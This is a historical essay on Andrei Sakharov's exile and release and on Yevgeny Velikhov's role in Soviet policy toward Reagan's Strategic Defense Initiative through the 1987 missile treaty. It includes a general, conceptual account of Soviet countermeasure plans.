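In the summer of 1974, as President Nixon was arriving to meet Brezhnev, Sakharov began a hunger strike to draw attention to human rights. His last meal beforehand was supper at his Moscow flat with Sidney Drell, an American physicist who later worked with him on arms control. Sakharov had already written to both leaders. *Letters and Statements, July 1974* (1974), an issue of the human-rights movement's samizdat bulletin, A Chronicle of Current Events, includes his request that they consider "problems of humanity and of basic human rights" as well as politics. Eight of the issue's 22 statements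 were his.

The Nobel committee awarded Sakharov the Peace Prize in October 1975 and called him a spokesman for the conscience of mankind. The Soviet government would not let him travel to Oslo, so Bonner read his lecture. Sakharov spent the day of the ceremony in Vilnius, where a court was trying his friend Sergei Kovalev, a biologist, in connection with the *Chronicle*. In a statement there, he said that governments should not make respect for human rights a condition of disarmament talks, because disarmament "must have first priority". He had argued in 1968 that peace depended on freedom in the long run, but he was not willing to delay a missile treaty until that freedom was achieved.

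Sakharov lost his protection in January 1980. After he condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in an interview with *The New York Times*, police seized him in Moscow and flew him without trial to Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. In *The social responsibility of scientists*, a letter that *Physics Today* printed for his sixtieth birthday in 1981, he wrote that he lived in almost total isolation and that the KGB had recently stolen his manuscripts and scientific notes. His physics institute kept him on its staff and a few colleagues travelled to see him, but their visits could not replace ordinary working life.

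From Gorky, Sakharov wrote an open letter, since reprinted by the Council of Europe, to Anatoly Alexandrov, the president of the Academy. Both men had signed the physicists' 1952 letter to Beria, when the signatories could tell him that he needed the physics they were defending. By 1980 the state had no military need of Sakharov, and the Academy's leaders did not protest publicly.

Kapitsa defended Sakharov in private. In November 1980, aged 86, he wrote to Andropov, arguing that a state gains nothing by persecuting people who think differently. In December 1981 he sent Brezhnev a short appeal to save Sakharov's life. Sakharov and Bonner were then on hunger strike because the authorities would not let Liza Alexeyeva join her fiancé, Sakharov's stepson, in America. Sakharov called her a hostage. The authorities let her leave after 17 days of the hunger strike.

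His longest protest was for Bonner, who needed to go abroad for heart surgery. Von Hippel writes that it lasted about a year, during which doctors repeatedly force-fed Sakharov before the government gave way. He also suffered three heart attacks in these years. His hunger strikes show the limits of his remaining power over the Soviet state. They won exit visas for two members of his family, because the leaders did not want a Nobel laureate to die in their custody, but they did not free the other prisoners he spoke for or change any policy.

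In 1983 Sakharov published an open letter to Drell on the danger of nuclear war, arguing that nuclear weapons are useful only to deter their use by others. But he also thought the Soviet Union had an advantage in large land-based missiles, and that the United States might have to build new ones before Soviet leaders would negotiate. Four members of the Academy denounced him in the press. He was an easy target because he seemed to recommend American missiles, and even readers who admired him might reasonably have objected. According to Physics Today, he told a Boston audience some years later that 1983 had been the year of greatest pressure. An abusive book about him and Bonner had appeared in 11 million copies and was sold in Soviet shops. His own essay had sold in similar numbers in the West, but Soviet readers knew it only from samizdat and foreign radio.

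Sakharov's knowledge of weapons was also no longer current. Since 1968 he had relied on published material and on what he remembered, much of it about designs the military had since replaced. Few foreigners doubted his authority, but officials in Moscow could now call him out of date as well as disloyal.

### Pressure from abroad

Sakharov believed that foreign scientists could help more than they supposed. In his 1981 letter he wrote that breaking off scientific contacts to protect innocent people was permissible and often necessary. He doubted that Soviet leaders ever saw most of the petitions sent to them, so he urged Western scientists to get their own governments' officials to raise cases in person. Several thousand scientists had pledged to boycott exchanges with the Soviet Union, and after his exile the US National Academy of Sciences had suspended its joint seminars for six months.

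The boycotts threatened a useful channel between the two countries, because discussions between physicists had helped to prepare the ABM Treaty. To try to preserve it, the National Academy opened a separate dialogue on arms control in 1981 with a group from the Soviet Academy, led by Velikhov. American scientists were refusing ordinary exchanges with Soviet colleagues because of Sakharov while discussing nuclear weapons with colleagues who did not speak up for him. This was defensible, and consistent with what Sakharov had said in Vilnius about putting disarmament first.

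Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, compared Sakharov's banishment with the treatment of Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance in 1954. Rabi argued that each government had made a martyr of a distinguished physicist, damaged its own reputation and deprived itself of a critic. The comparison is generous to the Soviet government, since Oppenheimer remained director of an institute in Princeton and could travel and publish. But Rabi was right that the banishment damaged the Soviet Union's reputation. President Ronald Reagan also sent birthday greetings and praised Sakharov as a Russian patriot. Such praise kept Sakharov's case in the news and made it easier for his enemies in Moscow to call him an American tool.

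Stone helped to start the American scientists' campaign to free Sakharov, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *A Discussion about Arms Control with Andrei D. Sakharov* (2000), a talk that von Hippel gave at the Installation. Gorbachev became head of the Party in March 1985 but took more than a year and a half to persuade the Politburo to let Sakharov return. The campaign had not persuaded Gorbachev's three predecessors to release him, so it cannot explain the release by itself. But it had made the exile a political problem for a leader who wanted better relations with the West and needed foreign scientists to come to Moscow. Von Hippel, who was arranging an international disarmament forum with Velikhov for February 1987, suspects that the authorities timed the release so that Sakharov's exile would not become an issue there.

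In December 1986 Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov at his flat in Gorky to tell him he was free to go. Sakharov replied that freeing him was not enough and that all political prisoners should be released. Gloria Lubkin, the editor of *Physics Today*, recorded that he reached Moscow on 23 December. Within two months he was publicly advising Gorbachev not to let SDI stand in the way of cuts in nuclear missiles.

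## Velikhov and the Soviet answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1987

While Sakharov was in Gorky, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov was advising the Soviet leaders on the Strategic Defense Initiative from inside the government. Like Sakharov, he believed that a missile shield in space would not work. Soviet papers that researchers have since studied only partly support the claim, made in popular histories, that he talked Gorbachev out of building a Soviet shield.

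### A physicist who stayed inside

Velikhov was born in 1935, fourteen years after Sakharov, and made his name in fusion and lasers rather than bombs. He did his thesis work at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, where veterans of the bomb project were trying to control fusion for peaceful use. His lifelong friend Roald Sagdeev, who joined the institute in 1956, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that the work was so secret they could not say the word "plasma". Velikhov's first paper, on conducting fluids flowing through a magnetic field, later helped astronomers explain how matter falls into black holes.

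Velikhov developed generators that made electricity by sending a rocket's exhaust through a magnetic field, and by the age of 30 he was running a division of several hundred people. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence, discussed a 20-megawatt version with him and thought car batteries could have done the same job. The military had more use for Velikhov's powerful lasers, which brought him into contact with the weapons ministries. He also advised the Central Committee on advanced weapons, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). The Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1974 and made him a vice president in 1978.

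Velikhov took over the Soviet fusion programme from Lev Artsimovich, who had discussed missile defence with the Americans in the 1960s. The programme worked with Western laboratories, and Velikhov visited Princeton several times. He spoke English and could travel, so American scientists knew him personally, unlike the designers at the Installation, whom they could not know. He also knew the Soviet leaders. Yuri Andropov, who became head of the Party in 1982, put him on Central Committee working groups. According to von Hippel and colleagues, he and Gorbachev had been friends since their student days. Gorbachev took him to London in 1984 for the visit after which Margaret Thatcher said she could do business with Gorbachev.

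Sakharov had concluded in 1962 that nobody could sit on two chairs at once. Velikhov did so for most of his life, which limited what he could say in public. Peace Magazine reports that Gorbachev asked him in 1989 to chair the new parliament's committee on the armed forces, but the weapons industry wanted its own man and Velikhov's name disappeared from the list. He still kept working with Gorbachev. He told an American friend, "You should not fall dead before you are shot," when hardliners were gathering strength in 1990.

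In November 1991 Velikhov, the director of the Kurchatov Institute, took decrees to the airport for Russian President Boris Yeltsin to sign, and they saved the institute. He later chaired the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, and under Vladimir Putin he was the first head of the Civic Chamber, a body meant to link citizens with officials. He died on 5 December 2024, aged 89. In a 1997 interview with Spencer, *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he said he had not joined the opposition to Gorbachev because fusion and his other projects lasted much longer than any political situation.

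### The secret commission

Velikhov had already reviewed a similar Soviet plan before Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. In the late 1970s Vladimir Chelomei, a leading missile designer, tried to persuade Brezhnev to build a shield of interceptors orbiting the Earth. The leadership asked Velikhov to examine the plan. "We found all the holes in it," he told Spencer, and the government rejected it as too costly and too easy to attack. Velikhov dated the decision to 1979.

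In March 1983 Velikhov was in Washington for a meeting of the Soviet and American academies' arms-control groups. By his own account, he warned the Americans that somebody would soon propose a missile shield, and they told him it would never happen. Reagan proposed one in a speech a week later.

Andropov quickly accused the United States of trying to make Soviet retaliation impossible, but his government was slow to study the programme. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitaly Kataev, an adviser to the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry. Kataev's notes list about twenty meetings of the Military-Industrial Commission for the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with Reagan's plan. The omission was less negligent than it looks, because the American government did not formally set up SDI until January 1984.

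The Military-Industrial Commission appointed a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives under Velikhov to study directed-energy weapons, which destroy a target with a beam of light or particles. The group concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Velikhov remembered that Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, asked him at the end of 1983 to chair such a group. It was probably the same one, although Podvig does not mention Ustinov's request. The group's report was still secret in 1997, and Podvig learned its conclusion from a former official and a memorandum of December 1986.

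Soviet engineers had good reason to be sceptical about lasers. The government had ended a large programme called Terra-3 in 1978 because its lasers could not destroy warheads. Velikhov had worked on battlefield lasers. His group's forecast proved right, since the Americans had moved SDI away from beam weapons by the end of the 1980s.

But officials in 1984 could read a forecast about the year 2000 either as a reason to ignore SDI or as a warning that they had fifteen years to catch up. Internal reports of the time recommended more research on beam weapons, and Podvig thinks this may have helped the defence industry ask for money.

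Velikhov had more success with anti-satellite weapons. After his return from Washington he spoke to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff, and in August 1983 Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing them. Velikhov told Spencer that "we succeeded in putting on the moratorium". Podvig agrees that scientists helped, though he also traces the announcement to earlier Soviet attempts to ban weapons in space. Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan had drafted an appeal for such a ban before Reagan spoke. The moratorium covered only tests, and in November 1984, two weeks after the second American trial of a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at satellites, the Soviet government ordered a similar missile.

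### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Velikhov's second, public effort was the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which he founded in 1983 because American groups such as the Federation of American Scientists did not want to deal with the official Academy. The committee was separate from the Academy mostly in name, since Velikhov was an Academy vice president and his deputies also worked in its institutes. Sagdeev directed the Space Research Institute. Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer turned military historian, headed the political-military division of the institute that studied the United States. Sergei Kapitsa, Pyotr Kapitsa's son, presented a popular television programme about science.

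In 1983 the Committee of Soviet Scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American scientists still opposed missile defence. The Federation replied that they did, and its leaders visited Moscow that November. Each side had reasons to exaggerate the other's standing. Frank von Hippel, the Federation's chairman, later suspected that his hosts used the Federation's grand name to suggest that all American scientists supported them, although it had only about 5,000 members.

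The Americans brought detailed technical criticism. According to von Hippel, Garwin was key in explaining to the Soviet scientists how vulnerable huge laser stations would be in orbit, and how hard it is to tell a warhead from a lightweight decoy in space. The two sides openly discussed subjects that secrecy normally kept apart. Garwin also recalls meetings at which all the Soviet participants would leave the room and Velikhov would assure the Americans that no word would be missed, which they understood to mean that somebody was recording them.

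In 1984 a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin published the Committee's main study, which compared two responses to SDI. A symmetric response would copy it with Soviet missile defences and weapons in space. An asymmetric response would let the Americans build their shield while the Soviet Union found cheaper ways through it. The study recommended the asymmetric response as more effective and much less costly.

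Velikhov made the case to American readers in *The Washington Post* in June 1984. After an editor complained to him that Soviet authors took half a year to deliver an article, he wrote one overnight, then waited three months for permission to publish it. He dated the conversation to 1983, so either the wait was much longer or he misremembered the year. Soviet critics of SDI faced an awkward question about why Moscow should object to a system that would not work. Velikhov answered in the article that even a useless shield would undermine the ABM Treaty and stop both countries from cutting their missiles.

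The Committee's study also gave a more alarming answer. In a chapter on the use of space weapons against targets on the ground, Sagdeev and Kokoshin warned that beams would be especially effective in a first strike against command centres. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have neglected this fear. Soviet officials avoided the name SDI and spoke of "space-strike weapons". In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Americans were really developing a new offensive weapon that could deliver a first strike almost instantly.

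The fear that missile-defence lasers could be used for attack had some basis. In May 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set a city on fire within minutes. Garwin and two other physicists reviewed the problem for the US State Department in March 1986 and judged that lasers would be poor at starting fires and useless against missile silos, though they might damage parked aircraft or blind people over large areas. They concluded that nuclear missiles were far better for attack, and Reagan told Gorbachev the same at their Reykjavik summit that October. This could reassure an American adviser, but Soviet officers judged a weapon by what it could do and gave little weight to its owners' stated intentions.

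Velikhov also encouraged the fear. In a December 1986 interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*, 1986), he said there was no scientific reason to separate defensive technology from offensive. This was true of the physics, but the leadership then found it harder to accept that it should worry less about the missile shield, as he and other Soviet scientists wanted, because they were also saying the shield might be used to attack.

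SDI had no settled design. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, how it would protect America depended on whom you asked. So a Soviet scientist could show that one version would fail and still face an official worried about another.

### How to defeat a shield in space

The case for an asymmetric response depended on how missiles fly. During the boost phase, the first few minutes, the engines burn brightly enough for satellites to detect, and a single hit destroys all the warheads because they are still on board. The warheads then separate and coast through space for about twenty minutes before they fall back into the atmosphere. SDI's planners wanted weapons in orbit to attack missiles during the boost phase.

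Faster-burning engines would leave less time to attack missiles during their boost phase. If a laser station needs ten seconds to destroy one missile, it can destroy 30 during a 300-second boost phase, but only 10 if new engines cut that phase to 100 seconds. A missile that burns out sooner also burns out lower, where the air partly protects it from X-rays and from interceptors that travel too fast to survive in the atmosphere.

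Spinning the missile also protects it, because the laser has to heat one patch of the skin until it fails, and each patch now faces the beam for only part of every turn. On average, a patch receives 1/π, or about a third, of the energy it would receive if it always faced the beam, so the laser needs about three times as long. The station that could destroy 10 fast-burning missiles can now destroy only 3, and the Americans would need roughly ten times as many stations as against the original missiles. A layer of heat-absorbing material would lengthen the time further.

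Decoys become useful once the warheads are in space. With no air to slow it, a light balloon travels like a heavy warhead, so the defender must either tell them apart or shoot at everything. Soviet designers also studied warheads that could manoeuvre, and gliders that would fly most of the way inside the atmosphere, beneath a defence designed to hit targets in space.

The Soviet Union could also attack the shield itself, since satellites follow predictable paths and a laser station would be large and expensive. Soviet plans included ground-launched interceptors and "space mines" that would orbit near their targets. In December 1985 two Soviet military writers publicly listed space mines, laser-deflecting coatings and a larger number of more accurate missiles among the possible responses.

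The most elaborate proposal concerned the R-36M2, the largest Soviet missile, which NATO called the SS-18. Engineers proposed to replace its single second stage, which carried all the warheads, with eight smaller ones. If 100 missiles took off and the defence had time to destroy 100 targets after the first stages fell away, it could stop all 100 ordinary missiles. Against the new version, it would face 800 second stages, and 700 would get through. To stop them all, it would need eight times as many weapons within range, although the attacker had launched no extra missiles.

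The defence could avoid the problem by destroying each missile before it split, so the designers wanted it to split early. A poster among Kataev's papers compares the missile's performance with the lowest altitudes at which interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers could destroy it. The designers estimated that the change would not significantly reduce the weight the missile could carry. They also studied a similar design for a smaller missile, with five to ten second stages.

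These calculations came from people who wanted to build the missiles, and nobody tested them against a real shield. Some countermeasures worked only against particular weapons. Spinning a missile, for example, does not protect it from a solid interceptor, and by 1989 the Americans had turned from lasers to "brilliant pebbles", small interceptors in orbit. Many small satellites would also have been harder to shoot down than a few large ones. Faster boosters, decoys and eight second stages would still have helped, however, so the asymmetric argument did not depend on the Americans choosing lasers.

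### The decision of July 1985

In the usual account, told by the *Washington Post* journalist David Hoffman in his book *The Dead Hand*, Velikhov took this argument to Gorbachev and persuaded him. According to Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009), which summarises an article Hoffman based on the book, the Soviet weapons industry had plans to compete with Reagan, and Velikhov urged Gorbachev in 1985 not to carry them out. Velikhov suggested a different kind of response, such as building enough missiles to overwhelm any defence. Gorbachev preferred to persuade Reagan to give up the shield in exchange for deep cuts in missiles.

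Hoffman explained at the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* that he had found the Kataev papers and based his book on them. Podvig used the same collection and reached a different conclusion about 1985. On 15 July, four months after Gorbachev took power, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved most of what the industry wanted.

They approved two large programmes. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences. Its main project was a new missile defence for Moscow, which the ABM Treaty allowed, but it also included a successor to protect other administrative centres and military sites. Another project, Sambo, would have destroyed warheads just above a missile silo, apparently with metal rods. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered weapons in space, including lasers, interceptors and space mines. The purpose was to create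 "by 1995 a technical and technological base" for a layered defence if the country needed one.

The decision did not commit the government to deploy anything, and few of the projects were new, with many dating from the 1970s. SK-1000 also included the Energiya heavy rocket, the Soviet space shuttle, the Mir space station and almost every military satellite. Podvig suspects that the ministry grouped them together to get more reliable funding. Even so, Gorbachev's government had approved a symmetric response after Velikhov had argued against one for two years.

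In 1997 Velikhov partly admitted this. He told Spencer that the Central Committee and the ministries of defence and foreign affairs had believed the Americans were so far ahead that they would build the system in any case. They pressed this view on Gorbachev, he said, and "I was not strong enough to counteract it."

The government's way of making decisions also favoured the industry. Westwick describes how the Ministry of General Machine Building pressed for a space programme to match SDI, and identifies its research institute as a source of what one Soviet laser scientist called "hotheads". Officials who feared that missile defences would make war more likely had little influence, because the defence industry's procedures did not normally cover such questions. Arms control also seemed to be collapsing, as officials in Washington were discussing whether to stop observing SALT II, a treaty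 that limited long-range missiles. Leaders who disliked the industry's plan therefore had no convincing alternative. Velikhov had only needed to find the flaws in one designer's proposal in 1979, but in 1985 he faced two ministries and a plan with dozens of projects, and the United States was already funding its own programme.

Gorbachev had certainly heard Velikhov's argument. In September 1985, eight weeks after the decision, *Time* published an interview in which Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy". Von Hippel attributes the remark to advice from Velikhov and Sagdeev, probably correctly. But Gorbachev was funding missile defence research at the same time, so the interview shows only that he understood the argument.

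### What Velikhov told the public

In December 1985 Velikhov, Sagdeev and two other officials held a press conference in Moscow. When someone asked whether the Soviet Union would try to match SDI, Velikhov replied, "We are not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. He added that Soviet scientists were developing responses that would be twice as cost-effective as SDI.

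The government had approved D-20 and SK-1000 five months earlier. Velikhov may not have known every detail, because secrecy divided the programmes into compartments. He could also have defended his answer by saying that nobody had decided to deploy a shield. But he had chaired the state's study of beam weapons, so he must have known that the ministries were working on them, and his listeners would have taken his answer to mean that they were not.

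A year later Velikhov told an American interviewer that the Soviet Union had no group with an economic interest in the arms race, because it had no private arms makers. Individual careers might depend on weapons, he said, but it was easier to convince an individual of the national interest. Podvig, however, describes ministries using SDI to win money for projects they had wanted for years. Velikhov knew that ministries could lobby without private owners, having failed to stop them that summer.

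In 1997, when he no longer had a Soviet government to protect, Velikhov still said, "We don't spend any money on Star Wars." This was wrong if he meant research on missile defence and space weapons, but closer to the truth if he meant additional spending, because much of the 1985 package already existed.

Velikhov's public statements helped American opponents of SDI, who could argue more easily for restraint if the Soviet Union appeared to be showing some. They also helped him keep the permission he needed to speak to those opponents. But he could not tell foreign scientists everything about Soviet programmes, and those who relied on his word were sometimes given misleading information.

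### The flight of Skif-DM

The Skif spacecraft is an example of how the symmetric programme lost its political support. It began in 1976 as a project for a satellite that would destroy other satellites with a laser. By 1984 it had produced no hardware, because nobody had a laser suitable for space. The ministry ordered a demonstration craft that would carry a laser of about one megawatt, developed for an aircraft. Westwick's example of a laser strong enough to destroy a rising missile has a power of 25 megawatts.

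The decision of July 1985 sped up the project. The ministry needed something ready to fly in 1986, even if it was little more than a model, and the result was Skif-DM, also known as Polyus. It would fly on the first Energiya rocket, and together they would show that Soviet industry could build large systems in space. Skif-DM was 37 metres long and weighed 80 tons, too large to fit inside the rocket's nose cone, so engineers strapped it to the side.

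By the autumn of 1986 the spacecraft was more than a model. It carried a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, and targets that it would release and track. It would also test a way to vent gas from a laser without pushing itself off course. It had no working weapon, but all its experiments would help to develop one.

In October 1986 Gorbachev went to Reykjavik and offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles if Reagan would accept limits on SDI, above all on tests in space. Velikhov attended as an expert and worked overnight in a group on military questions. The talks failed over SDI. Gorbachev could now hardly launch a Soviet laser platform while demanding that the Americans keep theirs in the laboratory.

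In February 1987 the commission in charge of the flight cancelled the experiments with the targets and the laser gas. Westwick writes that Gorbachev personally forbade the tests at the last minute. Podvig's dates suggest that the commission had already cancelled them three months earlier, and that the last-minute decision was whether to launch at all. The Politburo approved the launch only just before the flight.

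Energiya took off on 15 May 1987 and performed well. Skif-DM separated from the rocket but was facing the wrong way when it fired its engines to enter orbit, and it fell into the South Pacific. Westwick blames a faulty guidance sensor and Podvig a software error. Podvig thinks the failure spared Moscow a serious diplomatic embarrassment, since the Americans would have seen a successful flight as a test of a space weapon. Nobody formally ended the project, but all work on its successor had stopped by September.

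Velikhov does not appear in Podvig's account of these decisions. In 1985 Soviet leaders wanted Skif because they thought it would help preserve the balance of power, but by 1987 they saw it as an obstacle to an agreement. The negotiations changed their minds more than any new finding about lasers did, and Velikhov's technical case had not changed since 1983.

### The asymmetric response becomes policy

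The Soviet leadership took up the alternative, countermeasures to an American missile shield, only after the Reykjavik summit. On 14 October 1986, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and defence industry to speed up this work. The industry's plans went to the Defence Council, the leadership's committee on military affairs, in July 1987, and the government approved them soon after. The Committee of Soviet Scientists had recommended this policy three years earlier.

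| Programme | Approved | Main contents | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Ground-based missile defence, chiefly for Moscow | Moscow system entered trial service in December 1989 |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Missile defences and weapons in space, with most other space projects | No sign of beam-weapon work after 1987 |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | August 1987 | Missiles and warheads able to get through a shield | Its special countermeasures never entered service |
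| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | Summer 1987 | Weapons against satellites, and the means to track them | One anti-satellite system served from 1991 to 1993 |

Soviet estimates put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R, the anti-satellite half of the asymmetric response, at about 5 per cent of D-20's and less than 1 per cent of SK-1000's. These figures exaggerate the savings, because they cover only half of the plan and SK-1000 included the space shuttle. But the designers mostly used technology they already had and did not need a breakthrough in lasers.

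Podvig argues that the plans also gave the leadership the confidence to pursue cuts in missile forces, because the military now had a detailed answer to the obvious danger in any agreement that left SDI alone. A memorandum of January 1987 examined that danger, a scenario in which both countries cut their forces by half and the United States then abandoned its treaties and built a shield. Most of the countermeasures remained plans, for use if the talks failed or the Americans left the ABM Treaty.

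It is harder to say how much of this policy came from Velikhov's scientists. They had argued for it early and in public, and Velikhov said that Gorbachev "caught on". But missile designers also knew about countermeasures, and some of the projects had begun by 1984. The designers had their own reasons to like an asymmetric response, too. Chelomei's old design bureau, which had once tried to persuade Brezhnev to build a missile shield, was the only missile bureau without a long-range missile in development. In 1987 it won approval for Albatros, a long-range missile with a gliding warhead meant to evade the American shield.

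Velikhov's advice failed in 1985, when the defence industry was united against it, and succeeded later, when part of the industry could profit from it. Its success also depended on Gorbachev wanting an agreement with Reagan more than he wanted to match him. The scientists had been giving Gorbachev a respectable technical reason to stop since before he came to power. This probably made it easier for him to overrule the ministries in 1987, though it had not been enough to make him refuse them in 1985.

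Von Hippel writes that within two years of the *Time* interview, Gorbachev phased out most of the Soviet SDI-type programmes he had inherited. The timing is about right, but "inherited" leaves out his own government's decision of July 1985. Von Hippel worked closely with Velikhov and knew what Velikhov was telling Gorbachev. Kataev worked for the Party's defence-industry secretary, so his papers are better evidence of what the ministries wanted than of what a friend like Velikhov told Gorbachev in private. The two kinds of evidence are reasonably consistent if Velikhov gave the advice in 1985 and Gorbachev took it two years later.

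### Whether SDI helped to end the Cold War

Admirers of SDI say it forced Gorbachev to make concessions by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford. The diplomatic record partly supports this view. Missile defence dominated the summits of 1985 and 1986, and at Reykjavik Gorbachev offered cuts that no earlier Soviet leader had considered. In December 1987 he signed the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, without getting any limit on SDI. Soviet officials also plainly feared American technology. Sagdeev later said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

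Podvig finds little support for the economic part of this argument. The most expensive Soviet projects, such as the Moscow defences and the Energiya rocket, began before SDI, and most of the others never went beyond paper studies. Defence industry officials did not seriously discuss moving money to civilian uses until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Podvig admits that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judges mainly by what the industry built and tested. He could therefore have missed some research spending, but he is unlikely to have missed enough to ruin the economy.

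Podvig also doubts that SDI brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks after it walked out in late 1983. Moscow returned with much the same positions as before. If its main aim had been to limit SDI, it should have offered to give up more missiles in exchange, but it did not. In his view, the leaders wanted cuts anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle. SDI made agreement harder and strengthened the people in Moscow who benefited from confrontation. The package of July 1985 is his best evidence for this.

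Some defenders of Reagan's policy make a political argument instead of an economic one. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, replied to von Hippel that the United States had deliberately tried to weaken the army's influence in the Politburo so that Reagan would have someone to talk to. His first example is the supply of anti-aircraft missiles to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, which he dates to the start of Reagan's presidency, although American Stinger missiles did not reach the Afghans until 1986. SDI seems to have had the opposite effect at first, since it gave the Soviet weapons ministries a new argument for funding.

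Westwick dates the Soviet retreat later than most accounts do. Gorbachev separated SDI from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in early 1987, but his diplomats went on linking it to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the link without the approval of the agencies that usually decided such questions. As late as May 1988 Gorbachev complained to Reagan that SDI would lead to weapons that could strike the Earth from space. Podvig holds that the Soviets had effectively given up the issue by December 1987. Both can be right, because diplomats kept objecting to SDI after the ministries had stopped spending much to counter it. Westwick's dates do count against any claim that one scientist's advice suddenly ended Moscow's fear of SDI.

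The planned shield encouraged Soviet designers to improve their large missiles, although American planners had also hoped it would persuade the Soviet Union to stop investing in them. The Soviet government cancelled the Albatros missile in 1989, but its glider flew twice in 1990. In February 2004 Russia tested the glider again and presented it as an answer to a new American missile defence.

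## Sakharov, Velikhov and the decision of February 1987

After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Soviet Union refused to cut any of its nuclear missiles unless the United States accepted limits on SDI. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this condition for medium-range missiles in Europe, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty on them. Two weeks before the announcement, Sakharov, who had returned from exile less than two months earlier, had publicly urged Gorbachev to drop the condition for all missiles. He spoke at a forum that Velikhov had helped to organise, and Velikhov argued against him there.

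### The Reykjavik package

At Reykjavik the two leaders discussed cutting every type of long-range nuclear weapon by half. They also agreed to remove their medium-range missiles from Europe within five years. The Soviet Union would keep 100 medium-range warheads in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. Gorbachev offered these cuts only as a package, which required Reagan to promise to stay within the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Soviet side wanted this to mean that SDI would stay in the laboratory. Reagan refused, so neither set of cuts went ahead.

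The Americans wanted to go on testing missile defences for ten years while both countries got rid of their ballistic missiles. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that this would require "an exceptional level of trust", according to the National Security Archive. Reagan was just as suspicious, complaining in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviets had tied every area of nuclear arms control to the aim of killing SDI. Nitze also objected on legal grounds that the words "research" and "laboratory" do not appear in the ABM Treaty.

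Soviet leaders at first thought the deadlock would help them. At a Politburo meeting two days after the summit, they called their new platform "a strong position" for winning over public opinion, particularly in Europe, according to the record published by the National Security Archive. But Europeans who wanted the missiles gone could see that the two governments had already agreed how to remove them, and that the Soviet condition about SDI was preventing this. The condition also kept American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from which, as Podvig notes, they could in theory hit Soviet targets at very short notice.

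### A conversation the KGB recorded

The American government had asked for Sakharov's release before the Reykjavik summit. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide, writes in *Notes from the Politburo Session* that Reagan agreed to go if Moscow resolved the case of Nicholas Daniloff, an American reporter it had arrested, and responded to a list of dissidents headed by Sakharov. On 9 December three officials, including Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, advised the leadership to let Sakharov return. In their memorandum, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017), they predicted that foreign journalists would again gather in his flat and that he would go on defending human rights, but they thought his return would have "fewer political costs now than his continued isolation". The KGB would take measures to "neutralise" his behaviour.

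In early February, *Soviets invite dissident* (The Press, 1987) reported that Sakharov would be invited to a Moscow forum on nuclear disarmament, the first such invitation he had received. On the evening of 11 February, three days before the forum opened, Jeremy Stone and Frank von Hippel of the Federation of American Scientists visited his flat. Von Hippel recalls that the doorbell rang every ten minutes or so, and that Bonner told them to ignore it because it was "just the KGB".

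Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and take the opportunity for cuts. He argued that Reagan's successors would abandon the programme as unaffordable, and that the United States would not break the ABM Treaty while the two countries were making progress on reductions. Sakharov replied that he had been thinking along the same lines.

Sakharov had probably reached this view before Stone arrived, and the Americans seem to have given him reassurance more than a new idea. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1987), published the following month, Stone wrote that he had brought a two-page paper arguing for "disarmament now", and that Sakharov was pleased to find it similar to his own. Sakharov had already planned three speeches, and he had said in 1975 that disarmament must come first. But Stone thought that Sakharov and Bonner had been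 afraid Sakharov would stand alone on this point. Both thanked the Americans for their support, and Stone noted that Bonner had never thanked him like this in his ten years of defending Sakharov.

Von Hippel had less success. He and his colleagues had estimated that nuclear attacks aimed only at the other side's nuclear forces would still kill tens of millions of civilians. He wanted both countries to stop planning such attacks and keep only enough weapons to make each other cautious. Sakharov thought it virtually impossible to persuade military leaders to accept this.

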